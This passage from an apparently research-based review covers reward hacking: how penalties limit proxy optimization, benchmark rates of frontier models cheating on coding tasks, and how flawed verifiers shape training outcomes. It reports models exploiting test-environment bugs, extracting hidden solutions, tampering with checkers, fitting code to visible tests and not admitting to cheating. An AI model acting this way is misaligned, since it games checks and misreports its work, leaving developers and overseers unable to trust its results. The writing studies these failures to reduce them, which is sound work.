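where χ² is another measure of how far the agent has moved from the trusted behavior. Suppose r is 0.8. If the proxy gain is 1.5 and χ² is 4, the true gain is at least 0.375. If the agent pushes the proxy gain to 1.7 but χ² rises to 9, the lower bound is negative, so the theorem no longer rules out harm.

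The χ² measure penalizes very unusual behavior much more heavily than KL divergence does. Laidlaw and colleagues apply it both to an agent's individual actions and to the situations the agent gets into. Giving a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action, but it can lead to dangerous glucose levels.

The table shows the true reward in four of their tests. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

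| Task | Trusted behavior | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, usual KL penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

In every row, optimizing without a penalty was worse than not optimizing at all. The χ² penalty achieved more than 80% of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin dosing, but only about 11% in pandemic policy, where the best policies apparently lay far from the trusted one. These figures also overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers report results for the best penalty strength on each task, and a developer who can't see the true reward would have to guess that strength.

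They did not train the chatbot on its "true" reward, which came from a large reward model like Gao and colleagues' gold model, because they found that enough optimization could exploit that model too.

### How often current models cheat

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the designer wanted. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures it with coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger ones generally cheated more.

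Later models have not all followed this trend. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems in 2026, compared with 45.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt against hacking reduced the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

Cheating also occurs when an honest solution exists. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary of a report by the independent evaluator METR, reports cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's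 new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) instead plants known loopholes in its tasks so that software can detect whenever a model uses one. This method misses any loophole that the designers did not plant.

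These rates come from tasks that are unusually hard, impossible or deliberately exploitable, so they do not show how often models cheat in ordinary use. They also do not show whether strong optimization causes the cheating. Testing that requires comparing the same model before and after training.

### Whether more training makes it worse

Many developers now train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way, including GPT-5, took a shortcut when asked to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The models instead listed the direction of each train, which satisfied the checker without stating a rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had not had this training, did not use the shortcut. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison suggests,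 but does not prove, that the training caused the shortcut.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) followed the same models through training. One 7-billion-parameter coding model's rate of hacking on a separate coding test rose from 4% to 41% after training on examples and then with reinforcement learning. In the original task, models could tamper with the checker. On the new test, they wrote code to fit the visible test cases. The models had apparently carried the habit of exploiting a score over to a different kind of exploit.

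Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two models on ordinary coding tasks and, separately, on tasks that rewarded hacking. On impossible coding problems, the first model hacked 0.5% of the time after the ordinary training and 52% after the training that rewarded hacking. The second model's rates were 6.4% and 13%. The choice of what to reward mattered far more than the use of reinforcement learning itself.

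Training for more steps does not always increase hacking either. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) doubled training on easy coding tasks from 400 to 800 steps and found almost no change in the hacking rate. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on a popular set of coding tasks, using either the original tests, which accept some wrong programs, or a much larger set. After 400 steps, the original tests had inflated the measured reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the model trained with the larger set did only 0.20 points better. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training.

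Other rewards do get worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI checker graded answers against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger checkers then examined the criteria that models had newly learned to satisfy. The share that the panel rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The measured reward kept rising while the panel's scores leveled off.

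One explanation for the flat results is that training often just filters the answers a model already gives. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, 10% are wrong but accepted by the checker, and the checker rejects the other 50%. If training removes the rejected answers and keeps the rest in proportion, 80% of the model's answers will be correct and 20% will be wrong. Wrong answers that earn a reward have doubled, but so have correct ones, and the model is much more useful. Zhang's results fit this account, because the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs.

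In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested when training departs from simple filtering. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem. At the start, about 13% of the network's rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share averaged 16% at the end of training, with individual runs between 2% and 56%. With training steps three times as large, the average rose by 60 percentage points.

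The network uses the same connections for every problem, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem also makes that answer more likely on others. If the checker rejects it on most of the others, training makes it less likely again. A mistake that the checker accepts on almost every problem can therefore become more common, while one it accepts on only a few tends to disappear. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this explains why studies of larger models disagree.

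Even with the same checker, the same amount of optimization can help one model and harm another, because the effect also depends on the share of hacked answers at the start. In a simple simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training steadily improved correctness when that share was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

### Better rewards or weaker optimization

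Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of better rewards in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of security rules allowed or blocked an action. The rules were simple enough for a program to calculate exactly which facts determined each decision, so the researchers could compare any flawed checker's scores with the true score throughout training. The true score started at 0.731, and each run lasted 150 steps.

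| What the checker rewarded | Score it reported at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the relevant facts | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Enough facts to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| The relevant facts, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Only the correct decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The two checkers in the middle rows did not penalize padding, so the model learned to cite more and more facts. If an explanation cites eight facts and only three matter, the exact score is about 0.55, but a checker that tests only whether it cites enough facts gives it a full score. All three flawed checkers reported higher final scores than the exact one, so a developer who compared only the reported scores would not have chosen the best model.

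Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each checker rated the worse of two explanations higher before any training. The checker that required enough facts did so 21% of the time, and the one based only on the decision did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet the second did less harm, because it soon gave every explanation full marks, which left the model with nothing to learn in 137 of the 150 steps. A checker's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do. Errors do the most harm when they reward something the model can easily do more of.

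Some flaws were harmless. A checker that confused a few closely related facts still raised the true score, to 0.844 in one run and 0.806 in another. In ten further runs with other models and settings, the checker that required enough facts always did worse than the exact one, by varying amounts.

Which errors are fixed also matters. In Li and colleagues' experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors from the checker led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points. The better repairs targeted wrong answers that the network gave on many problems. Zhang's stronger tests, by contrast, made the score reflect the model's performance more accurately but hardly improved the model. In the study of graded criteria, stronger checkers reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

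Weaker optimization has also helped, but by less. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots. In one setting, the robot safely completed 43.8% of tasks without selection and 48.7% when the highest-scoring of 75 candidate actions was chosen. Choosing at random, with better odds for higher-scoring actions, raised this to 53.0%, but making the choice much more random lost most of the gain. An intermediate amount of randomness worked best, and finding it required knowing which tasks the robot had actually completed safely.

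*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) combines the two approaches. It lowers the scores of answers when the reward model is uncertain about them, instead of keeping all answers close to what the original model would write. The developer can then optimize harder where the score is more trustworthy.

Holding back on optimization sacrifices gains when the checker is exact. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, a developer who refused to train the model would have avoided the harm from the flawed checkers but lost the 0.14 gain from the exact one, which held up on security rules the model had never seen in training. The experiment used a small model and only 150 steps, so it does not show that any amount of optimization is safe. Few tasks can be checked so completely. Even in coding, where developers often treat a passed test as proof of success, nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs that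 Zhang examined from one model contained real bugs.
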